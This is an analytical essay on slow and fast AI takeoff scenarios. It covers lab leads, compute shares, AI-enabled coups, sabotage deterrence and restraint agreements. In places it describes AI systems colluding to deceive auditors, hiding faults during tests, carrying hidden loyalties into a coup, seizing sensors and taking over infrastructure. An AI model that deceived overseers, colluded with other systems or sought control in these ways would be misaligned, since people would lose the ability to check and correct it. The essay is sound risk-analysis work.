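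The Hugging Face attack lends some support to the worry about collusion, because many agents cooperated on something nobody had asked them to do, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. But those agents all came from one company. Systems from rival labs might have conflicting goals, and each could win people's trust by reporting the others' plans. An AI growing more slowly than its partners would also have reason to betray them before it fell too far behind, though near parity would weaken that motive. A fast takeoff still makes collusion harder to stop, because people would have only weeks to notice that systems they relied on to check each other had begun to cooperate.

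### Ranking the four sources

No data can settle how much each source would contribute to catastrophic risk in this case. The following ranking is a judgement, and each source's place in it depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

1. **Structural risk** comes first because the race makes the other three worse, by cutting the time for alignment, safeguards and testing. This assumes that no law or enforceable agreement makes all the leading labs slow down together. The pauses of 2026 suggest that such an agreement is possible, but nobody has tried to keep one while capability doubled every month.
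2. **Misalignment risk** comes second, and is the likeliest direct cause of a catastrophe. This assumes that finding and fixing faults takes longer than a doubling of capability, and that the labs' systems share faults or could collude. If their faults were independent and aligned systems could contain the others, misalignment would fall below misuse.
3. **Misuse risk** comes third on the assumption that the labs keep their strongest models from criminals for most of the year. If one of them published its weights or sold access with poor safeguards, misuse could move to first place within weeks. Parity does limit one kind of misuse, the seizure of power by a leading lab or government, because rivals have the means to resist.
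4. **Accident risk** comes last, on the assumption that most malfunctions stay local and people can repair the damage. It would move up if governments rushed AI into missile warning or the command of nuclear weapons, where a single false alarm could start a war.

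## How could one actor keep a lasting lead while AI advances slowly?

If AI capability doubles every two years, a leader has to be six years ahead to be eight times as capable as its nearest rival. No lab has recently had a lead close to that long. GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of the benchmark rankings, and most leads since then have lasted weeks. Any account of a slow takeoff under one leader therefore has to explain how the leader gets so far ahead and why its rivals spend years failing to copy it.

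### Pulling away without a sudden jump

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines that the leading AI companies stop publishing their research early in the transition but keep reading everyone else's. Investors give some of them huge sums, or governments nationalise them and fund them almost without limit. The best project starts a year ahead of the second best, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months midway through the transition. By then, progress is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, so six months brings as much change as 5 to 50 years did then. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that such a future would include one project able to take over the world, though he later withdrew the argument behind that figure.

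In a later retelling, AI systems with various faults already work throughout the economy, and each has reasons to obey the law. One of them buys more computing hardware than the others and spends more on improving itself. This speeds up its research and widens its lead until it can defeat all opposition. The lead grows through years of reinvestment, without a sudden jump in ability.

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) describes a different danger that also requires no sudden jump. Sotala argues that an AI needs only enough skill in one kind of attack to overcome human defences. His example is an AI that is better at biological warfare than people are at stopping it, and moderately good at logistics. It releases plagues, then rebuilds using legally bought drone factories and abandoned buildings. A small edge might be enough, because defenders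 have to stop every attack.

Kokotajlo's leader has to overcome rivals that have advanced AI of their own, so it needs a broad lead. Sotala's AI has to beat human defences only once, and might do so even if a rival lab were just a month behind. Sotala shows how a slow takeoff could end in a takeover, but doesn't explain how anyone could stay six years ahead.

### What could hold rivals back for years

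Computing power is the easiest advantage to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading labs used in December 2025, in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | OpenAI's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.1 |
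| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 2.8 |

None of these ratios is close to 8, and a lead in chips doesn't last long. OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million during 2025, so it added more than three quarters of that total within the year. At that rate of growth, SpaceXAI was only about eight months behind. A lab that wanted to stay ahead would have to outspend its rivals every year.

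Rivals can also rent computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use and get most of them from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. By Epoch AI's count, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply, and Epoch AI thinks the five labs together probably used less than half. A challenger with enough money could therefore find capacity, unless the owners refused to rent it out.

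Kokotajlo guesses that a company with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably get far enough ahead. OpenAI had 28 percent of the five labs' computing power, and Google DeepMind had 26 percent. If each lab's share of research matched its share of computing power, and the five labs did nearly all the research, both companies would be close to his threshold and neither would be far ahead of the other. A 30 percent share could give one company a long lead only if many much smaller groups did the rest of the research.

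Export controls have produced a larger gap, but between countries. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of a world total of 20 million, with a range of 9 to 24 percent. China will find it hard to close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

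Smuggling, renting chips abroad and exemptions all weaken the export controls. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips flowing into China through Malaysia. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China its H200, a better chip than the H100. The controls also don't hold back a leading American lab's American rivals.

Secrecy would hold back rivals wherever they are. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy can, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for about five years without much income from sales. But that would cover only half of a ten-year takeoff, and a long takeoff gives spies more chances to succeed and employees more time to leave.

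A company could instead sell its AI and use the income to maintain its lead. More use could then improve the AI and attract more users, a feedback loop that Sytsma calls a development flywheel. The company could also buy chips that its rivals can't afford, which he calls the hardware moat. Efficient rivals can reduce such a lead. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released a model called R1 that appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma argues that such efficiency closes the gap in capability but not necessarily the gaps in use and infrastructure. Selling AI also lets rivals distill the company's models, so it can't get the full benefit of both revenue and secrecy.

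Regulation could protect a leader if, for example, only the largest company could afford the tests required for a licence. The protection would last only as long as lawmakers and competition authorities allowed it, and foreign labs could ignore the licence requirement.

A government could do more by merging the labs in its territory. The five labs in the table together have 3.5 times OpenAI's computing power. If the American government also took over every chip that the five largest owners hold, it would have about 14 million H100-equivalents, roughly five times as many as China can use. A fivefold lead equals only about one year's growth at OpenAI's 2025 pace, although China would need much longer to grow that much if it couldn't buy the chips. A merger would also remove the competition that had pushed the labs forward, some researchers would probably leave, and other governments would have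 a strong reason to pool their own resources.

### Could a leading country outgrow everyone else?

The routes described so far require the leader to hold its rivals back. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether economic growth alone could widen the lead, without war or any breach of international norms. He calls his conclusions tentative.

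Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, but Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI can do both mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

He illustrates the idea with the curve

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

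where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose that country A starts with twice the output of country B, that A grows at 5 percent a year at first, and that the two neither trade nor share technology.

| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio | Time until A next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
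| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 years |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 5 years |
| 15 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 19 | 40 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 months |
| 19.8 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 | 5 weeks |

Trade changes the result because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else traded together, the other three quarters would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already produce more than half together. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI might raise the country's own share above half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent of world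 output.

No country makes everything it needs, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. In that case, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could threaten to stop trading to get better terms. It might also withdraw from trade gradually and only grow more slowly for a while.

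Davidson thinks the spread of technology is a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He expects technology to spread by default because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Competing American companies would rush to make such deals.

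He concludes that the leader can outgrow the rest of the world only if it tries hard to stop technology from spreading. The American government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies, make the country poorer for a time and shut out other democracies. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort, using obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

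A bloc's members would have to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country could forbid part of its economy from breaking away.

His second argument is that a country could gain a lasting lead by taking unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have an enormous economic advantage. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of this energy, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output through better technology. Once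 technology stops improving, other countries would catch up, unless the leader had already taken 90 percent of the resources in the solar system.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he thinks is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion worth of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else's combined within nine months. Davidson first expected capital to double about once a year after AI reaches human level, but later came to think faster growth was more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would have to keep its monopoly for almost nine years, during which governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

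### The "decisive economic advantage" model

Sytsma models the same possibility with two economies. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback between AI capability, AI use and investment makes an early lead grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term describes the capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to use it.

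Each of 4,000 simulations starts with the leader 3 to 24 months ahead and tracks the two economies for 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies move back towards parity. In about half, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's annual income.

About half of Sytsma's runs reached the hundredfold mark, but that share is not a forecast, because it depends heavily on the values he fed into the model. One setting determines whether a gap in AI quality tends to shrink or widen by itself. He drew its value evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs began with a gap that tends to widen. Of those, 1,942 (nearly 80 percent) reached the hundredfold mark. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (between 5 and 6 percent), 80 of them because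 of the hardware moat. Sytsma's results therefore suggest that reinvestment can produce dominance even when better AI doesn't speed up AI research, but rarely does.

The model includes the spread of technology, which Davidson considers the main obstacle, but it has only two economies, so a coalition can't form against the leader. A lead in the model can grow from a head start of a few months, whereas Davidson's account requires the leader to have half of world output.

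Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income reached five times its own. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and its access to hardware prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps that came from reinvestment, but only about 12 percent of those with self-reinforcing AI progress. A leader that depends on reinvestment alone is therefore much easier to stop. Weak measures that began early did more than strong ones that began late.

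### Would the takeoff still be slow when the gap became decisive?

Kokotajlo's "soft" takeoff might not be slow in calendar time. At the upper end of his range, 30 years' worth of progress takes less than four months. That is a fast takeoff by the measure used here, even if progress is smooth.

In the example of countries A and B, growth looks slow for most of two decades, but A gains nearly all of its advantage at the end. A takes two and a half years to double when it is 5 times as large as B, but only five weeks when it is 100 times as large. Economic growth is different from AI progress, and AI might far exceed human ability long before output grew this quickly. Still, anyone who waited for a large economic gap before acting would then face very rapid change.

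In Sytsma's model, one economy's lead over another can grow slowly all the way to a hundredfold gap. With self-reinforcing AI progress, the median run that reached that gap took about 10 years, so the gap doubled about every 18 months, although some runs took only three years. With reinvestment alone, the median was about 14.5 years. However, the model tracks only the gap between the two economies, so AI itself could be improving at almost any speed.

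A lead is most likely to last through a slow takeoff if it rests on barriers such as chip controls, licences and secrecy, which hold rivals back without speeding up the leader. Governments can remove many of these barriers. If the leader instead stays ahead because its AI speeds up AI research, the same process that widens the lead also shortens the doubling time, and the takeoff may not stay slow.

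### Three leads from history

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander points out that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich without changing the balance of power. He thinks a country two years behind in AI would just have slightly worse AI, unless the takeoff were very fast. Three of history's longer or more complete leads are a harder test of that view.

Britain led the world in industry for about a century, from the 1780s until the United States overtook it in manufacturing late in the nineteenth century. To protect its lead, it banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Kokotajlo mentions these bans as a failed attempt to hoard technology. Samuel Slater, a trained textile worker, left England in 1789 having memorised the designs, and within a few years water-powered machines were spinning cotton in Rhode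 Island, about twenty years after they first did so in England. Industrial strength helped Britain rule an empire that eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land, but it never gave Britain control over France, Germany or the United States, which also industrialised.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was more complete but lasted only 49 months, and spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union end it. Germany had already surrendered and Japan was close to defeat when the monopoly began, although Alexander credits it with winning the Second World War. The monopoly gave the United States little control over its main rival, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own. The United States had perhaps nine bombs in mid-1946, and a longer monopoly might have brought it more influence as the arsenal grew.

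ASML comes closest to a lasting technical monopoly. It makes the only commercial machines that print chips with extreme-ultraviolet light, which manufacturers need for the most advanced processors. It shipped early versions around 2010, and chipmakers began mass production with them around 2019. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology. The machines are hard to copy because building them requires mirrors, lasers and thousands of other parts from specialist suppliers, as well as decades of practical experience.

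Yet ASML does not control the countries and companies that depend on it. It needs German mirrors and American light sources, and a few large customers buy most of its machines. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from selling them to China. Its monopoly has given power to the governments that can regulate it, and a leading AI company might be in the same position.

In all three cases, a lasting lead was not enough to control strong rivals. Britain dominated much weaker societies, which suggests that the size of the gap mattered more than how long Britain had been ahead. But none of the three technologies could do research or run a government, so a leader in AI may be able to do more with a similar margin than these cases suggest.

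### A ten-year takeoff with a six-year margin

Suppose the leading lab's AI matches human researchers in year 0, its capability doubles every two years, and the nearest rival anywhere in the world is always six years behind.

| Year | Leader | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 50 |
| 6 | 800 | 100 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 400 |

The leader has to gain its margin before year 0. If it starts six months ahead and its rivals then progress at half its pace, it needs 11 years to get six years ahead. A burst of progress that only the leader experiences would be faster. Three quick doublings would make it 8 times as capable as its rivals, and if everyone then doubled every two years, the rivals would need six years to reach the level the leader had right after the burst. The lead would last only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stopped them from repeating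 the burst.

From year 0 to year 6, only the leader has AI that matches human researchers. The takeoff stays slow only if this AI doesn't speed up research too much, perhaps because new ideas get harder to find or because experiments must wait for new chips. The leader must also prevent theft of its best model. To have an even chance of going ten years without a theft, it would need security good enough to limit thefts to about one every 14 years on average. A lead in hardware would still give some protection if secrecy failed.

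In year 6 the rival's AI also reaches the level of human researchers, and for this scenario to hold, the rival must not speed up either. If it doubled its capability every nine or ten months from then on, it would catch up by year 10. A rival that copied successfully from the beginning could catch up by then by doubling every 15 months. To prevent this, the leader has to keep getting the larger share of revenue and new chips for years after rivals have seen what its AI can do.

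The last few years depend more on politics. Eight labs at the rival's level could match the leader if they could pool their capability, and by then they would have had years to agree on it. The United States would have held at least two presidential elections since year 0, and any of them could have brought in a government that wanted to break up the leader or take it over. If the authorities split the company into two equal parts in year 9, each with a copy of the best model, the leader's six-year margin would disappear at once, although both halves would still be far ahead of everyone else.

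## Which dangers does a slow takeoff under one leader favour?

If capability doubles every two years, a leader with a six-year lead can stop for a month to test a model and still be nearly eight times as capable as its nearest rival. It faces little of the time pressure that makes a fast takeoff among equals dangerous. But nobody else has systems that could check or resist the leader's, so the outcome depends heavily on who controls the leader and what they want.

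### How a leader could misuse its own AI

People who try to seize a country usually need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They describe three mechanisms:

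- A head of state or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Nobody would be left to refuse an order.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems hidden loyalties. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. Such systems could also pass the loyalty on to the later models they help to build.
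- A few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the strongest systems for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. They could use these systems to gain power until they were able to stage a coup.

Exclusive access to powerful AI and hidden loyalties both work better for a leading lab without close rivals. A lab that is far ahead has exclusive access automatically, because no other lab can offer the courts or the opposition an AI of similar ability. Hidden loyalties are harder to find if the best independent model available to auditors has an eighth of the leader's capability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, access for several parties and, for critical government systems, AI from several independent suppliers. With only one supplier at the frontier, a government would have to accept much weaker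 systems to follow the last recommendation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar point against an American national project to build superintelligence. An AI that could overpower foreign armies would give whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, the same advantage over the rest of their own country. A project meant to defend democracy could therefore end it. They suggest that such an AI should put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as we expect soldiers to refuse illegal commands, but they doubt that a hurried and secret project could work out how to build one that does. A leader in a slow takeoff has no need to hurry, though it may still need secrecy to protect its lead.

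### What the extra years do for each side

Courts can act during a slow takeoff. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025. A case of about five years could end halfway through a ten-year takeoff, but would last several times as long as a nine-month one. Even ten years might be too short, since the government dropped its case against IBM in 1982 after 13 years.

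Plots to seize power also become harder to hide as the years pass. Suppose each insider has a 2 percent chance per year of exposing the plot. With 20 insiders, it has a 67 percent chance of staying secret for one year but only about a 2 percent chance of staying secret for ten. AI could remove much of this protection by doing most of the plotters' work, because a plot that needs just three insiders has a 55 percent chance of staying secret for ten years.

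The leader can use the same years to entrench itself. It can hire former officials, pay for political campaigns and become a supplier that the army, the tax office and the hospitals can't do without. Most of this is legal, so opponents may never see an obvious moment to resist. Meanwhile, the number of people who could resist falls. If an organisation replaces 15 percent of its remaining human staff with AI each year, about half are left after four years and about a fifth after ten. It has the most staff at the beginning, when the orders they ought to refuse may still look harmless.

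Time probably helps the leader's opponents early on and the leader later. It also matters whether the leader is a company or a government. A dominant company still faces a government with an army and the power to seize its assets. If the government owns the leading project, the only checks at home are its courts, voters and officials.

### Misuse by outsiders

Criminals and terrorists are worse off in a slow takeoff under one leader, provided that the leader guards its models. Suppose they get a dangerous capability three years after the leader does, and defenders need six months to prepare. If the leader warns the defenders at once and lets them use the new model, the defenders will be ready two and a half years before the criminals and terrorists have the capability.

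Public sales with weak safeguards, or a single theft, could remove this delay however far the leader was ahead of other labs.

### Misalignment: when fixes work and when they hide the fault

If engineers need two months to find and repair a fault, they can complete 36 repairs in a row during a six-year margin. Whether this makes the final systems safe depends on how far short-term, case-by-case fixes are enough to make AI systems behave properly in every situation they will actually meet. Clarke and Martin call this the "hackability" of alignment. For each fix, developers must notice the fault and then find a remedy that works.

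Hackability makes little difference in a fast takeoff, because there is no time for repeated corrections. Clarke and Martin think moderate hackability is the most dangerous in a slow takeoff.

| How far short-term fixes work | Likely result in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| All the way | Developers correct faults as they appear, and the most advanced systems are safe |
| Hardly at all | Small disasters continue, and people may stop development before a large one |
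| Until systems become too capable | Each repair seems to succeed, people hand over more control, and a later fault is beyond repair |

A scenario from Christiano shows how the danger in the third row could arise. An AI that runs a factory colludes with the AI auditors to report an excellent quarter. People discover the fraud and respond with better sensors and stricter audits. These measures work for years, but they also train later systems to make everything look good to the people watching. Eventually the systems take control of the sensors.

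Repairs can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a model has 90 faults that testing can reveal and 10 that it conceals during tests. Each round of repairs removes half of the visible faults. After five rounds, about three visible faults remain, so testers see 97 percent fewer faults than at the start. All 10 concealed faults remain and now make up more than three quarters of the total.

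Clarke and Martin see a strong case that, without new techniques, training will lead to this middle range. Developers train systems to produce results that people approve of, which works only while people can tell good results from results that merely look good. If that is right, a slow takeoff helps only if the leader uses the time to develop better inspection methods, because more rounds of the same repairs would mostly make the leader more confident.

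Having one leader relieves some of the pressure to ignore warnings. Competition is the usual explanation for why, in stories of slow AI takeover, people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. A lab six years ahead can withdraw a faulty model without losing first place. But the leader's customers still compete with one another, and those who profit from a faulty system may lobby to keep it. Having a single supplier also would not prevent a related danger listed in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), in which every AI system does what its users want, but competition makes people rely on AI more and more until they no longer control their own institutions.

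A single leader also has no independent rival to expose its mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that alignment researchers may need frontier systems as assistants as well as objects of study. If only the leader has such systems, only its staff and invited guests can do the most relevant work, while everyone else studies models that are up to six years out of date. The leader could train several models to check one another, but the same people would choose the methods and might build the same flaw into all of them. If copies of one flawed model already run a country's factories, banks and drones, they could take over with much less ability than a system that starts with nothing would need.

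### Accidents: better lessons and a single supplier

A leader with years to spare can release each model to a few customers and fix the problems that appear before releasing it more widely. Engineers and regulators can still use what they learn from small failures, because next year's systems are only about 40 percent more capable than this year's. Hospitals and power companies also have time to train staff and keep manual controls working.

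Dependence on one supplier makes rare, large failures worse. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many machines by hand.

Suppose ten AI suppliers each serve a tenth of all hospitals, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of a serious failure. On average, 1 percent of hospitals lose their AI each year. The average is the same if one equally reliable company supplies them all, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that every hospital loses its AI at once. Over ten years, the risk is almost 10 percent. The leader could reduce it by updating customers in groups and keeping older versions ready, but would have less commercial reason to do so than a firm whose customers could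 leave.

### Why rivals might attack a leader

Racing should decline if the other labs or states decide they cannot win. But if the leader is a state, or a company that other governments regard as an arm of a state, another state that expects to lose its independence for good may look for a way to stop the leader by force.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing to build it, then the race could also lead to war. Other nuclear powers would see the project as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. In one war game they cite, the players who were behind in the race regularly started military conflicts, though people may take risks in a game that they would avoid in government.

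They argue that a project might avoid provoking an attack if its rivals fail to see what superintelligence could do, don't know how close the project is, or think they have a good chance of winning. A slow takeoff under one leader makes all three less likely. Rivals have years to understand the danger and to notice the factories and power stations, and a state six years behind will not expect to win. Spying could reassure that state by helping it catch up, but then the leader would lose its lead.

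A simple calculation shows what might tip the decision. Suppose a rival state values its independence at 100, domination by the leader at 0, a successful attack at 60 because of the cost of the war, and a failed attack at 0. Let q be the chance that it ends up dominated if it does nothing, and s the chance that an attack succeeds. Attacking has the higher expected value when

60s > 100(1 − q)

If an attack has a 50 percent chance of success, the rival attacks only if it is more than 70 percent sure of being dominated. If the leader lowers that chance to 20 percent by dispersing and protecting its data centres, the rival has to be more than 88 percent sure. But a rival that expects the leader to do this may attack before the protection is finished.

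Promises can lower q. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. If adversaries were already very confident that it would gain and abuse such an advantage, convincing them otherwise would probably take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. Less confident adversaries would be easier to keep below the point at which they would start a war. In the example above, a promise that reduced the expected chance of domination from 80 to 60 percent would prevent an attack with even odds of success.

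Slow progress can itself reduce the temptation to go to war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance or clearly justifies a war. If the leader is always eight times as capable, its rival is not falling further behind in relative terms, which gives his point some support. The most dangerous years may be the earlier ones, when the leader is still building its lead and the rival can hope to stop it.

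### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, first by covertly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by damaging the hardware. The threat of sabotage is meant to keep any state from making such a bid.

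Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would work because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most labs have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They recommend that states agree on steps of escalation and ways to inspect each other's projects. Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build the next AI.

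Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that no obvious threshold shows when to attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might start a war by mistake. He adds that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of striking first. He recommends that both countries strengthen their defences so that an attack would achieve little, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

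Other critics question whether sabotage would deter anyone. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* challenges the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney argue that it is hard to retaliate reliably and to know who carried out an attack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue.

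Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a dangerous project directly, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. Even a state that refused to stop would have to divert money from research to protection. They also think red lines can be somewhat vague, like the American threat to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In their view, any race to superintelligence would create a danger of war, and MAIM would give states a more orderly way to manage that danger.

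MAIM fits a slow takeoff under one leader poorly for two reasons. First, if AI takes over research bit by bit, there may be no identifiable moment when the leader crosses the clearest red line. Second, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM requires projects to be secure enough to keep their AI from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage. A leader that wanted to stay six years ahead would try to keep those states out too. But a slow takeoff would give states years to negotiate red lines and learn what each kind of sabotage provokes.

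### The case for holding back together

Katzke and Futerman prefer an international agreement to any national project. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above about 11 percent.

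Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best for each state whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, represent it with payoffs of 3 each if both states show restraint and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether winning alone is better than shared restraint. Winning alone is worse than shared restraint if the winner is likely to lose control of its AI, suffer an attack or lose its democracy.

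Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead, has a different objection. He argues that if a lead of a few months would be decisive, a state could secretly break the agreement and win before anyone responded. This is a serious problem in a fast takeoff, but a much smaller one if a cheating state would need years to get far ahead.

But slow progress makes inspection harder. Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and separate from the wider economy. In a slow takeoff, the leading systems might be the same ones that run banks and factories. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a slow leader would gain a decisive military advantage, since its rivals could see the danger early and its advances would spread across borders. Chip controls and secrecy might prevent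 that spread, but would also give rivals more reason to fear the leader's intentions.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead could be the main protection against disaster. An alliance of democracies with only a two-month lead would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of China, but with a two-year lead it could spend six months on safety at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. Once its victory was clear, it could offer not to interfere with its rivals and to share the benefits with them if they accepted safety rules.

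He has a fast takeoff in mind, but a pause costs far less in a slow one. A leader with a six-year margin that stops for six months sees its capability ratio fall only from 8 to 6.7. The argument needs four premises:

1. The leader knows how far ahead it is.
2. It values safety enough to give up part of its lead.
3. It can give up part of the lead without losing the rest.
4. It uses the extra time well.

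Leaders have misjudged their margins before. In September 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, although it had tested one the previous month. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. A long margin leaves room for error, though. A leader that believes it is six years ahead but is only three years ahead can still delay for a year without losing its lead.

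The second premise is weaker. An organisation that got ahead by putting speed first may not change its priorities once it leads. It would also suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe while keeping most of the profit from an early release. Anthropic's current policy, under which it would pause only with a significant lead, shows that a company may at least plan to use its lead to pause. But a company or government that values safety may also value its own power, and might decide that the safest course is to make sure nobody can ever replace it.

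How much of its lead the leader keeps during a pause depends on what protects that lead. If rivals continue at their usual pace during a two-year pause, the margin shrinks to four years and the ratio to 4. If the lead depends on reinvesting revenue from new models, it may shrink further. Katzke and Futerman stress that spies could steal the model's weights. A pause would not prevent this, and rivals could use the stolen model to continue the research the leader had stopped.

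Extra time helps only if the leader knows how to use it. If alignment research needs more capable systems to study, researchers may soon run out of useful experiments during a pause. The leader can reduce this problem by slowing down instead of stopping, so that researchers have time to study each new level of capability. If fixes work only up to a point, the leader may also mistake a run of successful fixes for a solution.

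If each premise had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent. Trying to gain the lead can also create the danger that the lead is supposed to reduce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a racing state has reasons to avoid safety rules, and its example makes others more likely to race. A leader that already has a six-year lead can use it for safety, but that is a poor reason for several states to start competing for such a lead.

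### Ranking the four sources

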